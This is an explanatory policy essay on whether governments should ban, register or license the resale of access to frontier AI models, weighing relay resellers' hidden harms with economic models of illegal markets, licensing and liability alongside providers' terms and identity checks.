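# Whether to Ban or License the Resale of Access to Frontier AI Models

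## What it means to resell access to an AI model

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models available at a given time. Providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop these models and sell access to them over the internet rather than the models themselves. A customer's software sends text to a model through an API (application programming interface) and receives the model's answer the same way. The provider charges by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word.

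A reseller is a business that sells others the use of a model it does not own. Amazon, for example, offers Anthropic's Claude models to its cloud customers with Anthropic's permission. Many smaller resellers have no permission. They open accounts with the providers, sometimes under false names, and charge customers by the token to use them. Governments could ban resale, require resellers to register, or require them to hold a licence and undergo inspection. How well any of these policies would work depends a good deal on what each party to a resold request can see.

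### The path of a request

A coding assistant that runs on Claude stores the web address it sends requests to and a secret key that identifies the account to bill. To buy access from a reseller, a programmer who uses the assistant replaces both. The software needs no other change, as Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*.

Each request now goes to the reseller's server. It carries the name of the model the programmer wants, the conversation so far, any standing instructions and a list of the tools the model may use, such as running commands on the programmer's machine. With a coding assistant, the conversation often includes the project's source code. Encryption protects the request only until it reaches the reseller. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 resellers, describes how the server then decrypts the request, chooses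 a service to answer it, and forwards it over a second encrypted connection. The reseller has to attach a provider account because the programmer has none. Xie and colleagues describe software that picks an account from a pool for each request, switches to another when one fails, and counts the tokens for billing. The answer returns by the same route, and the reseller's server decrypts that too.

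The reseller can read, store or alter anything that passes between the customer and the model. A provider may promise not to keep prompts, but *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that this promise does not cover the reseller's own logs.

If a customer's request reaches the provider, the provider sees the text, the reseller's account and the network address of the reseller's server, but not who the customer is. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source programs that resellers can use to forward requests, and found that none of them tied each customer to a separate provider account by default. A hundred customers can therefore look like one. If one of them asks for help with a cyberattack, the provider can close the account, but this also cuts off the other 99, and the customer who asked can return through a different account.

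OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for developers, recommends but does not require that businesses attach a code for each end user to their requests, so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the whole organisation. Some resellers cooperate. Vercel's *Safety identifiers*, for example, explains how customers of the company's forwarding service can supply such a code. But a reseller that wants to hide its customers can leave the code out or make one up.

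The programmer sees an answer, a model name and a token count. The reseller controls the name and the count, so neither proves what happened after the request reached the reseller. Model substitution, which means selling the use of one model but answering with another, usually cheaper one, may not be detectable from a single plausible answer. Wu and colleagues add that when one reseller buys from another, even a visibly wrong answer does not show which of them caused the problem. Differences can also have causes other than fraud, since resellers convert requests between formats, reuse stored answers, or fall back on a second model with the customer's consent.

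Much of the argument for regulation rests on these gaps because they allow hidden harm, meaning damage from resale that the party able to stop it cannot see. For example, the provider cannot block an abuser it cannot identify, and the buyer may stay with a dishonest seller because they cannot detect the dishonesty.

### Five kinds of reseller

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audits suspect resellers. To decide which services to suspect, the researchers, at the German information security centre CISPA, compared whether each service publishes its route to the model, whose credential it uses, whether a verifiable company runs it and appears in a business register, whether it has terms and a privacy policy, whether it respects the provider's regional limits, and how it takes payment. To count as a "shadow API", a service had to give indirect access in regions that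 the provider blocks, sell that access on its own credentials or credits, and not publish its route.

Their comparison covers only documented channels and shadow APIs. The same points of comparison distinguish five kinds of reseller when applied to the whole trade.

| Kind | Route to the model | Credential in use | Who runs it | Paperwork | Regions | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised cloud channel | Published | Customer's cloud account | Large company | Full | Those the provider allows | Cloud bill |
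| Disclosed aggregator | Published | Aggregator's, or customer's own | Registered company | Full | Those the provider allows | Company billing |
| Company with a model inside its product | Often unpublished | The company's | Usually a registered company | Terms for the product | Wherever the product is on sale | Price of the product |
| Relay | Unpublished | The relay's, from a pool of accounts | Usually an individual | Often none | Blocked regions included | Personal Alipay or WeChat account |
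| Seller of stolen credentials | Hidden | A victim's | Nobody the buyer can identify | None | No limits | Buyer pays the thief; the victim gets the provider's bill |

A provider can see even less of how customers use its models through an authorised cloud channel than through other resellers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs the models itself. AWS's *Data protection* says that it copies each provider's software into accounts that Amazon owns, where the provider has no access to customers' prompts, answers or logs. Amazon therefore takes on part of the job of watching for misuse. AWS's *Data retention* lists three models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, for which Amazon keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have its staff review them. Customers who refuse cannot use these models unless they qualify for an exemption. AWS presents the review as the provider's condition for access. A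 reseller can evidently take on a duty to inspect customers' use, in this case under a private contract.

Disclosed aggregators pass requests to many providers and say publicly where they send them. The best known is OpenRouter, which reports more than 200 trillion tokens a month and 10 million users, figures that Sun and colleagues cite. It lists each provider's data policy and lets customers exclude providers. It says it stores prompts only if the customer agrees, except for suspected child abuse material and for some models whose use it or the provider monitors for abuse. It does record the size and timing of each request.

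Technically, an aggregator does much the same thing as a relay. Zhang and colleagues treat the use of a customer's own key as a sign of a documented channel, but OpenRouter also forwards requests using credentials it manages. It differs from a relay because it publishes the route requests take, has agreements with the providers, and is a company that customers could sue. A law therefore could not distinguish aggregators from relays by how their servers work.

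Companies that build a model into their own product are easy to overlook, because their customers do not think of themselves as buying tokens. Someone who pays for a contract-drafting tool or a tutoring app may be paying for rented use of a frontier model and may never learn which. Anthropic provides for such businesses in its documentation. A platform can create a "user profile" for an end user, or for a company to which the platform resells Claude, and attach it to requests. Permitted resale can therefore run through more than one seller before it reaches a user. (A program that someone runs privately with their own key is not resale at all, since nobody sells anything.)

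A relay, which Chinese developers call a transfer station, forwards customers' requests through its own accounts without the provider's permission. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that many relays run on a few open-source programs, chiefly one-api and new-api, which rotate the accounts, bill the customers and choose the model. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the programs themselves are lawful tools for spreading requests across accounts. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports about 1.25 million downloads of new-api. Outlawing the software would affect a great many people who don't resell access.

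Sellers of stolen credentials resell access to other people's accounts. The American research organisation MITRE includes an entry called *AI Service Proxies* in its catalogue of attack techniques, which describes criminals who break into accounts and resell access to them through proxy services. This kind of reseller overlaps with the previous one, because a relay's pool may include accounts opened with stolen cards. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, found the share hard to verify, and a relay's customers cannot tell whether its pool includes any. Theft and card fraud are already crimes, so a new rule on resale would add little against the thieves themselves. It might do more by making other resellers responsible for where their supply comes from.

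### Why people buy from relays

Many buyers care most about price. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, reports relays that sell Claude at about a tenth of the official price. Some of the saving comes from ordinary arbitrage, using free trial credits, unused quota, university discounts, or one $200 monthly subscription divided among several people. Willison, summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, says another source is unprotected customer-service bots, whose owners unknowingly pay for strangers' requests. Substituting a cheaper model allows a larger discount, and selling the logs may too. Several developers told the Chinese public that the discount is there to attract customers and the profit comes from the logs, though Qian could not establish how common this is. By comparison, OpenRouter gives a 1% discount to customers who let it use their prompts.

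Some people evidently buy from resellers for reasons other than a lower price. Ten of the 20 services that Wu and colleagues tested charged at least as much as the official API, though the sample was not random.

Some people buy through a relay, or reseller, because they cannot pay the developer directly. Opening an Anthropic account takes a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address, which a student in Chengdu may not have. A relay takes yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Regional blocks are another reason. Zhang and colleagues list China, Russia and Iran among the places where customers cannot reach OpenAI's API directly, and Anthropic does not allow sales in regions it does not support. The Chinese state also blocks some American models, according to *Inside the underground market for AI access*, a report by Okta, which sells identity checks. The buyers Qian describes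 include professors, students, hobbyists, programmers and firms that route internal work through a relay. Most seem to want a tool that they cannot otherwise get or afford, and a ban on sellers would not remove that demand.

Some buyers want a model's answers for distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and uses the questions and answers as training examples, so that the weaker model learns to answer similarly. Resale can help in two ways. A relay mixes one customer's questions with everyone else's, and MITRE warns that such mixed traffic makes misuse hard to detect. The relay can also sell its logs as training data, especially records of coding work in which a programmer has kept the good results and thrown out the bad. American officials and Anthropic have accused Chinese laboratories of large-scale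 distillation through networks of proxy accounts.

### The choices open to a government

The lightest approach a government can take is to leave resale to private contracts. The provider then writes the terms, looks for breaches and closes accounts. Zhang and colleagues report that the official terms forbid the resale of API keys. A reseller that breaks those terms is in breach of its contract with the provider, and a cheated buyer may have a claim against a reseller whose real name the buyer never knew. The provider does nearly all the enforcement, although the reseller is the one that knows who the customers are.

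A prohibition is a legal rule that forbids resale, or a defined kind of it, with penalties. The broadest version would require every reseller to stop. That would include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to Claude but do not own it, as well as OpenRouter and the maker of the tutoring app. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), drawing on the company's filing for a stock-market listing, reports that cloud companies brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates that the clouds kept about 16 cents of each dollar they collected in 2025. Anthropic would not lose all of that revenue under a ban, since many customers could open accounts with it directly. But the ban would end the part of the trade in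 which a known company already answers for its customers, and a legislature seems unlikely to pass it without exempting the clouds.

Exemptions narrow a ban on resale, and the wording then matters a lot. A ban on undisclosed resale requires the reseller to publish who it is and where it sends requests. A ban on unauthorised resale makes legality depend on the provider's permission, so a private company decides, customer by customer, who commits an offence. An aggregator that published its route but lacked one provider's consent would be legal under the first wording and illegal under the second. A reseller that had consent but kept its route secret under a confidential contract would be illegal under the first and legal under the second.

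Registration requires less of resellers, who must only enter their names and details in an official list before they trade. Buyers can use the list to identify a reseller in a complaint, and police can use it to find the reseller's address. The list does not show whether a reseller delivers the model it sells. The effectiveness of registration would depend largely on a matching duty for providers, such as having to refuse bulk accounts to anyone not on the list.

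Licensing with inspection goes further. A reseller needs a permit that carries duties, and officials check that it meets them and can withdraw the permit. The law could require a reseller to deliver the model it names, check its customers' identities, send the provider a code for each customer, or limit what it keeps in its logs. The state would have to carry out inspections, because without them a permit is just a more expensive form of registration. Inspectors could also learn things that outside testers cannot. Wu and colleagues had to infer what relays were doing from answers, token counts and account balances, but an inspector with the power to open a reseller's books could compare the tokens it bought from Anthropic with the Claude tokens it sold.

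Any of these laws could also place a duty on buyers, such as using only listed or licensed sellers. A company with auditors might obey, but the rule would be much harder to enforce against students and hobbyists, many of them outside the country that passed it.

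## What theory predicts of a ban and of a licence

### The price of a banned good

A ban on a good seldom ends its sale. People who keep selling risk losing their stock and paying a penalty, and they charge customers for that risk. Economists have worked out how much they should charge, mostly for drugs. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) gives a formula that fits relays with small changes.

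Suppose that a relay spends c on each unit of access it buys, and that the police or the provider stop a share p of its sales. On each stopped sale the relay loses what it spent and pays a penalty F. It collects the price P only on the sales that go through, which are a share 1 − p of the total. If competition drives profit down to zero, then (1 − p)P = c + pF, and the break-even price is:

P = (c + pF)/(1 − p)

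In the paper, Becker and colleagues add a term, A, to the top of the fraction for what sellers spend on avoiding capture. Setting A to zero gives the formula above. A also includes the cost of having no courts to enforce contracts. For a relay, it would cover new phone numbers, replacement accounts and the work of making many customers look like one.

A relay also has something to sell that a drug dealer lacks, which is its customers' logs. If logs bring in L per unit, customers have less to cover:

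P = (c + pF − L)/(1 − p)

In an invented example, the official price of a unit is 1.00, and the relay gets its access for 0.20 a unit through free credits and shared subscriptions. The penalty is 0.50 for each unit stopped, and logs bring in 0.10 per unit. A relay that buys 100 units spends 20. If the authorities stop one sale in ten, it pays 5 in penalties. It earns 10 from logs, so to break even it must recover the remaining 15 from the 90 units it sells, or about 0.17 a unit.

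| Share of sales stopped | Break-even price, relay that sells logs | Break-even price, relay that keeps none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

If the authorities stop 30% of sales instead of 10%, the relay's price more than doubles, but it is still only 36% of the official price, so buyers get a large discount. On these numbers, the authorities would have to stop 60% of sales before a relay that sells logs lost its price advantage. If they stopped only 10%, the penalty would have to be eight times the official price of whatever the relay had sold to have the same effect.

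A relay that keeps no logs does worse than one that sells them at every level of enforcement. At p = 0.1, it needs to charge 0.28 to break even, while its rivals can charge 0.17. If it matches their price, it loses 0.10 on every unit it buys. It can start selling logs, close, or look for customers who will pay extra for a promise of privacy that they cannot check. The ban does not create this disadvantage, since with no enforcement the break-even price would still be 0.20 without log sales and 0.10 with them. Enforcement may make it worse. If relays earn log income even from sales that fail, the gap grows from 0.11 to 0.14 as p rises from 0.1 to 0.3. If only completed sales produce a log worth selling, the gap stays at 0.10, and relays that sell logs charge 0.18 at p = 0.1 and 0.40 at p = 0.3.

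Model substitution lowers c in the same formula. If the authorities stop 30% of sales, a relay that sells logs and substitutes a model costing it 0.05 breaks even at a price of 0.14, compared with 0.36 for one that sells logs but delivers the real model. Finding out how common each practice is, and what relays actually charge, requires observation.

How much a higher price reduces use depends on how readily buyers cut back. Becker and colleagues report that estimates for illegal drugs centre on an elasticity of about −0.5, meaning that a 10% rise in price cuts consumption by about 5%. If relay customers behaved like that, the price rise from 0.17 to 0.36 would cut relay use by about a third and raise total spending on relays by 46%. This is the paradox in their paper. When demand is inelastic, "resources are actually drawn into the drug business" as enforcement tightens.

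Relay customers would probably respond to a ban in different ways. A programmer in London can switch to the official API once the discount shrinks. A student in Chengdu without an overseas card has no similar alternative, and a laboratory that wants a frontier model's answers for distillation may find no good substitute at any price. A ban would then first drive away the buyers whom providers would gladly serve directly, and the remaining customers would increasingly be people whom providers turn away.

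Becker and colleagues also conclude that, with an elasticity of −0.5, enforcement is worth its cost only when the harm to others is more than twice the value to users. Most resold use is presumably harmless and valuable to the buyer, so a ban on all resale would have to prevent very large harms in a small number of cases to pass this test. A ban on a narrower class of resale, where harm is more concentrated, could pass more easily.

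The same paper contains the best theoretical argument for a legal, regulated trade. Becker and colleagues compare a ban with a tax on legal sales, backed by penalties for evasion. If legal firms are still slightly cheaper than underground ones after the tax, buyers choose the legal firms and the underground trade disappears. A licence that costs money to obtain and keep resembles such a tax, so the result seems to favour licensing.

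However, it assumes that illegal sellers have higher production costs than legal ones. Becker and colleagues reason that illegal sellers would otherwise have dominated the market when it was legal. The assumption fails for relays, whose costs are lower because they get their supply below the official price. A licensed reseller that pays Anthropic close to 1.00 cannot compete on price with a relay that breaks even at 0.17. The formula suggests that the relay's cost, c, matters more here than the penalty. If providers closed off the free credits and shared subscriptions, and c rose to 0.80, stopping 30% of sales would push the relay's price to 1.21. Providers can do much of this without any new law, and neither a ban nor a licence would work well if they did not.

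### Buyers who cannot judge what they get

The price formula treats every unit as the same good, but a relay's customer cannot easily tell what they have received. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how this problem can damage a market, with used cars as the example ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car).

In Akerlof's model, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners know the quality of their own cars and value them at that figure. Buyers value any car at one and a half times its quality but know only the average quality of the cars on sale. At a price of 1, owners offer only the cars with a quality below 1. The average is then 0.5, which makes a car worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. At a price of 0.75, owners withdraw the better cars in that group too, and the average falls again. No cars sell at any price, although every car is worth more to the buyers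 than to its owner.

Akerlof applies the same reasoning to dishonest sellers and concludes that the damage they do includes the honest business they drive out as well as cheated buyers' losses. Suppose relay customers would pay 0.40 for the real model and 0.10 for a cheap substitute, and they believe half the relays substitute. They will pay at most 0.25. An honest relay that keeps no logs needs 0.28 even under light enforcement, so it leaves the market. Customers who work this out will then pay only 0.10.

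The relay trade has not collapsed, so the extreme version of the model does not describe it. Buyers may be able to judge quality a little, or the price may be low enough to justify the risk. Resale is worse than used cars in one respect, because the seller can change the product after the sale. A relay can deliver the real model on Monday and a cheaper one on Tuesday, so a customer can learn little about later requests from early tests.

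Akerlof lists the institutions that usually repair such markets, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. A guarantee is worth something if a court will enforce it. A brand lets buyers punish a bad seller by buying elsewhere, provided they eventually notice and the seller keeps its name. Carl Shapiro showed that sellers must also be able to charge more than their costs, or they will do better by cutting quality and keeping the difference until buyers catch on. An aggregator that publishes its route could meet these conditions, but a relay that has to change its name whenever the authorities close it could not. A ban would therefore remove most of the ways an honest relay could prove itself.

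Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) treats a licence as a minimum standard that bars sellers below a certain quality. This raises the average quality, so buyers become willing to pay more and better sellers who had left the market return. Leland found that such a standard improves welfare in a number of cases but does not generally produce the best possible outcome. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, it helps more where quality is cheap to provide. Delivering the real model is most of a reseller's expense, which strengthens the temptation to cheat once the licence is granted.

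Standards also keep sellers out. A licence that costs $50,000 a year equals 1% of sales for a reseller that sells $5 million a year and 50% for one that sells $100,000. Small sellers leave, and those that remain face less competition. Jonathan Berk, an economist at Stanford, told Stanford GSB (2018) that consumers can end up worse off, because the presence of charlatans already lowers prices and forcing them out raises prices. Someone who pays a relay a small fraction of the official price probably suspects something. But the argument covers only risks that buyers know about and bear themselves. If a relay's customer uses it to plan a cyberattack on a hospital, the customer's discount does not compensate the hospital.

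Leland adds that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Providers are the obvious choice to write a standard for resellers because they know the technology, but they also sell directly to the same customers. This gives them an interest in a standard that reduces the number of competitors, though the revenue they earn through the clouds limits that interest. A legislature that let providers write the standard would need a way to check that each requirement protects someone other than the providers.

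The effects of a licence also depend on what its standard covers. In Shapiro's model, even a well-chosen quality standard keeps out goods that some consumers would like to buy. A rule that resellers must deliver the model they name largely avoids this problem, since anyone who wants a cheaper model can still buy one under its own name. A rule that resellers must check customers' identities does shut out willing buyers, including people whose only reason to avoid the check is their nationality. Its supporters have to justify it by the harm it prevents to others, since it doesn't help buyers judge quality.

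Michael Metzger tested Leland's reasoning with a different model in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. He agreed that quality tends to deteriorate when buyers cannot observe it, but found that a minimum standard may or may not help, and that Leland's more favourable results fail under other assumptions about suppliers' costs. Proof that relays cheat their customers would therefore not be enough to justify a licence. According to the Healthcare Economist summary, Leland expected certification to work better than licensing in many cases. Under certification, officials tell buyers which sellers meet the standard and leave the others free to trade. This would suit customers who care about quality, but a customer who wants anonymity for a cyberattack would choose an uncertified seller.

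### Rules in advance or liability afterwards

Both a ban and a licence impose rules before anyone suffers harm, whereas liability leaves resellers free to trade but makes them pay for the damage they cause. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) identifies four factors for choosing between such rules and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

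Resellers know some things better than officials do, such as their own route, their logs and what kind of customers they serve. Liability makes use of this knowledge, because a firm handling hospital records has more to lose from a leak than one serving hobbyists, and so has more reason to take care. An official who cannot tell the two firms apart has to set one standard for both. Shavell showed in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) that the best single standard suits the average risk, so safe sellers take more care than they should and dangerous ones take less. A tutoring app and a relay with thousands of anonymous customers would both have to meet the same standard.

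Officials and providers know more about other risks. A reseller may see nothing odd in a stream of questions that a provider, comparing many accounts, recognises as distillation. Shavell's model has an extension in which only the regulator knows one part of the danger, and a standard can then correct for sellers who underestimate it. Liability also depends on what victims notice. Shavell (2008) argues in *Liability for Accidents* that liability has the advantage where victims naturally see how the harm came about, and that regulation may do better where finding out takes effort by the state. A company will usually not notice that its source code has reached someone's training data through a relay's logs.

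The tests of whether an injurer can pay and whether it is likely to be sued both weigh heavily against liability for relays. In Shavell's model, an injurer expects to pay the chance of a lawsuit multiplied by the harm or the injurer's assets, whichever is smaller. Suppose a leak costs a customer $100,000, one victim in twenty can trace the relay's owner, and the owner has $5,000. The owner then expects to pay $250 for the leak. The usual correction for injurers who often escape liability is to raise the damages in proportion, here to $2 million, but that makes no difference to an owner with $5,000.

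Sellers who cannot pay their penalties are a problem for bans too. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) uses the legal term "judgment proof" for people who cannot pay in full what they owe. If the police catch a relay's owner after it has sold access worth $100,000 at official prices, a penalty of 0.50 a unit comes to $50,000. If the owner can pay only a tenth of that, F is really 0.05, and raising p from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the relay's price only from 0.12 to 0.16. Becker and colleagues accept that the state would have to imprison such sellers or punish them in other costly ways. Shavell's other remedies include requiring anyone who takes up the activity to have a minimum level of assets. A licence could impose this by requiring a deposit, which would also keep out most of the individuals who now run relays.

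Running costs favour liability over licensing, because inspectors have to visit careful resellers as well as careless ones, whereas a court examines a seller's conduct only after something has gone wrong. Shavell (2012) shows that the negligence rule, under which injurers pay only if they were careless, saves on enforcement for this reason. Lawsuits are still expensive, and Shavell's 2008 survey cites estimates that every dollar reaching a victim costs a dollar or more in administration. But a licence that covered every company with a frontier model inside its product would include many firms that pose little danger, and inspecting them could easily cost more than the harm they do.

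The tests mostly favour contracts and liability for Amazon or Google, which have known addresses and large assets, and rules set in advance for relays. But regulation does better in Shavell's model because nobody may engage in the activity without meeting the standard, and the model assumes that everyone complies. Relays are the sellers for which the tests most strongly favour licensing, and they are also the least likely to apply for a licence. A relay owner whom no victim can find, and who has nothing to lose in court, can ignore a licensing law for much the same reasons as liability.

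In the 1983 model, a standard combined with liability usually does better than either alone, unless injurers are so poor or so hard to sue that liability adds nothing. The standard can be lower when it is combined with liability, because sellers who pose more danger and have assets at stake will do more than it requires. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) gives another reason for combining them. Courts make mistakes, and the fear of a mistaken judgment keeps firms out of useful trades, so a firm that meets a standard set in advance might deserve lower damages or none. A company might refuse to resell frontier models if a court could hold it responsible for a customer's cyberattack, but agree to do so if a licence limited that risk. The licence would then bring sellers into the trade, whereas Leland's critics emphasise that licensing can keep them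 out.

### Hidden harm under each course

One argument is that a ban increases hidden harm. In Becker and colleagues' model, sellers respond to a higher penalty by spending more on avoiding detection. A ban also changes who the sellers are. When the United States prohibited alcohol, most of the legal brewers left the market, and firms that were better at evading or bribing the police took over. A reseller with a company name and a privacy policy has more to lose from a ban than an individual with a messaging account, so it would probably leave first. Buyers would be left with sellers they could not sue, and providers would receive requests that were harder to trace. A licence would instead give officials each reseller's address and financial records, and perhaps a code for each customer.

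Defenders of a ban can reply that relays are already hidden, so a criminal penalty might not drive much more activity out of sight. A relay also cannot hide completely, because it has to advertise to strangers and accept their money, and police can buy tokens as easily as any other customer. This reply seems strong for relays but weak for aggregators, which operate openly. A ban on unauthorised resale could push an aggregator into hiding if it lacked one provider's consent.

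Becker and colleagues recommend that the state concentrate enforcement on small, young and financially weak suppliers, because these are close to quitting and their exit raises the price. They consider pursuing large, efficient suppliers a wasteful way to raise it. This could be bad advice for relays. The large relays hold the most logs and conceal the most customers, so a policy that raised the price efficiently could leave most of the hidden harm in place.

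The case against a licence is that officials may end up vouching for conduct they cannot observe. Token accounts give inspectors some help in detecting whether a reseller has substituted one model for another, though tests would have to show how reliably anyone can detect this. Copying of customers' logs is harder to detect, because a copy costs almost nothing, need not appear in the accounts, and can leave the building on a memory stick. Buyers who trusted the licence might send such a reseller their most sensitive work, which they would never have sent to a relay.

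Let d be the chance that inspectors discover a licensed reseller selling logs, and V the value, per unit sold, of the future business it would lose with its licence. The threat of losing the licence deters only if d × V is at least L, the value of the logs per unit sold. If logs are worth 0.10 and the chance of discovery is one in fifty, V has to be at least 5.00, or five times the official price, which no reseller's margin could support. If the chance is one in two, V has to be at least 0.20. Limiting entry helps here, because a licence that few firms can get is worth more to those who hold one. But it harms customers and the small resellers that might have behaved well.

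Supporters of licensing can answer that a licence does not have to cover everything a reseller does. Officials could limit it to identity checks, customer codes and token accounts, which all leave records, and state that it offers no assurance about logs. Buyers might miss the distinction, but officials would at least not be certifying something they had never checked.

A ban has the advantage of a clear line. Becker and colleagues cite Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer's (2001) argument that a ban can be easier to enforce than a tax, because finding the goods is evidence of a crime, while proving that someone evaded a tax takes more work. A prosecutor who found a banned relay would not need to show that it had copied anything or swapped any model, and a payment company could close its account without investigating how it treated its customers. Becker and colleagues answer that finding illegal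 sellers usually takes considerable public resources, and that counting those resources often reverses the conclusion.

A ban and a licensing law also draw similar lines. A licensing law forbids resale without a licence, so an unlicensed relay commits an offence by operating, just as it would under a ban. A ban that exempted cloud providers would need someone to maintain a list of exempt sellers. The two laws differ in who can become a permitted seller, on what terms, and whether anyone checks the sellers afterwards.

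Someone who favours a ban would therefore have to show that enforcement could remove most of the relays' price advantage, or that removing only part of it would deter harmful customers as well as thrifty ones. They would also have to show that the relays still trading afterwards would be no worse than those trading now. Someone who favours a licence would have to show that sellers or buyers who now operate unseen would move to the licensed trade in worthwhile numbers, at prices close to the official one, and that inspectors could detect the abuses the licence covers. A relay whose discount comes from stolen cards or the sale of logs would fail an honest inspection, so it has no reason to apply for a licence. The buyers most likely to move are those who use relays because they cannot pay a provider directly, but a licensed reseller could attract them only where the provider let it sell.

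## Providers' terms of service and access controls

Providers' contracts now govern most resale, and in enforcing them the providers do much of what a licensing authority would do.

### What the contracts allow

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow a business to use Claude in products for its own customers. The business may not resell the service "except as expressly approved by Anthropic", or help anyone else to do so. The terms do not define resale. A contract-drafting tool that runs on Claude is clearly a product, and forwarding raw requests through a relay is clearly resale, but a chat app that adds little more than its own branding and a monthly fee could count as either.

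The services agreement OpenAI used in May 2025 forbade customers to resell or lease access to their accounts, or to "buy, sell, or transfer API keys from, to, or with a third party". OpenAI kept both clauses in the version it agreed for US government buyers in April 2026. A ban on trading keys is easier to apply than a ban on resale, because nobody has to decide whether the buyer received a product. OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* also forbid customers to sell, give away or trade credits, and OpenAI can cancel the credits without a refund if they try. Google Cloud's general terms have also long barred customers from reselling its services.

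OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* warns customers against "accessing or offering access" outside the countries it lists. The word "offering" extends the warning to resellers, including one in Singapore with customers in Shenzhen.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Resale | Only with Anthropic's express approval | No resale or lease of account access |
| API keys | Customer answers for all activity under its account | No buying, selling or transfer |
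| Products for others | Allowed | Allowed |
| Training competing models | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Unsupported regions | Customer and its users must keep to the list | No use and no offer of access |
| Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups | Barred if the group holds more than 50% | No general bar |

Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and use of the service. This duty applies to the business that holds the account, which is responsible for what its users do, but the terms do not require it to know their names. A tutoring company with 50,000 pupils could therefore answer every question about itself and still be unable to identify a pupil who asked about nerve agents.

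### Approved resellers

Anthropic has approved several routes to Claude, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds and a network of partner companies. It can attach conditions to its approval and withdraw it, so the arrangement works as a private licence.

A buyer on an approved route usually has two contracts, one with the seller and one with the provider, while a relay's customer has no contract with the provider. For example, Carahsoft, which sells software to the US government, takes an agency's order for Claude, but the agency also accepts Anthropic's terms, including its rules on use and regions. Anthropic (2024) wrote similar terms for customers who reached Claude through Google's Vertex platform, and did the same for Amazon's Bedrock. These terms let Anthropic hold the end buyer to its rules directly, even on Amazon's cloud, where only Amazon can read the requests.

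Approval also brings legal protection. If someone sues a paying customer because Claude's answers infringed a copyright, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay the judgment, as long as the customer followed the terms. This is a small private version of Schwartzstein and Shleifer's idea that firms that meet a standard should face less liability. The protection gives companies with lawyers a reason to buy from an approved seller, but it will probably not matter to a student who wants cheap tokens.

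Large resellers negotiate their own terms. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company typically relies on custom contracts with large partners to secure compliance and ensure that the partner's product "provides for safety at scale". These contracts are generally confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given reseller has promised to check its customers' identities or to pass on a code for each customer. The conditions of a public licence would at least be published.

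### What each check can establish

OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024 without a government order to do so, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. It also refuses payment methods from outside its supported countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. When a request comes through a reseller, these checks apply only to the reseller's server and card.

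In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's regional limits to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever it operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel these companies to share data or help the intelligence services wherever they are, and that they could use Claude's answers for distillation. TRT Afrika's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called it the first public move of its kind by a major American AI company and put the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

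Ownership can be hard to trace. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm. The Beijing company's indirect stake in the firm is only 36%, but it controls the firm through the holding company. Anthropic's rule also covers ownership structures that subject a company to control from an unsupported region, so the firm would presumably be barred. Finding this out requires looking up the shareholders of both the firm and the holding company in the right registers, and Anthropic's announcement did not explain how it would check. The rule also has little bearing on a typical relay, which is run by an individual with a messaging account rather than a company with shareholders.

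TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026. Anthropic later added checks on businesses. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, digital documents and student cards. Someone who verifies an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI also sometimes asks for a government identity document, and tells users in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it cannot make exceptions.

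An identity check is the most useful of these controls against a reseller because it identifies someone the provider can ban or sue. It establishes who held the document on the day of the check, but not who sends requests a month later, whom the account holder works for, or who the account holder's customers are. Anthropic was still targeting relays in its enforcement in July, three months after the checks began.

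A provider can look for accounts that many unrelated people seem to share. Anthropic checks for signs such as the time zone set on a user's computer, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. It has also used its own records to accuse operators linked to Alibaba of running thousands of fake accounts. But a tutoring company's account also looks shared, because it serves many unrelated people. A time zone is even weaker evidence, since a Chinese engineer visiting London for work may not change the clock on their laptop.

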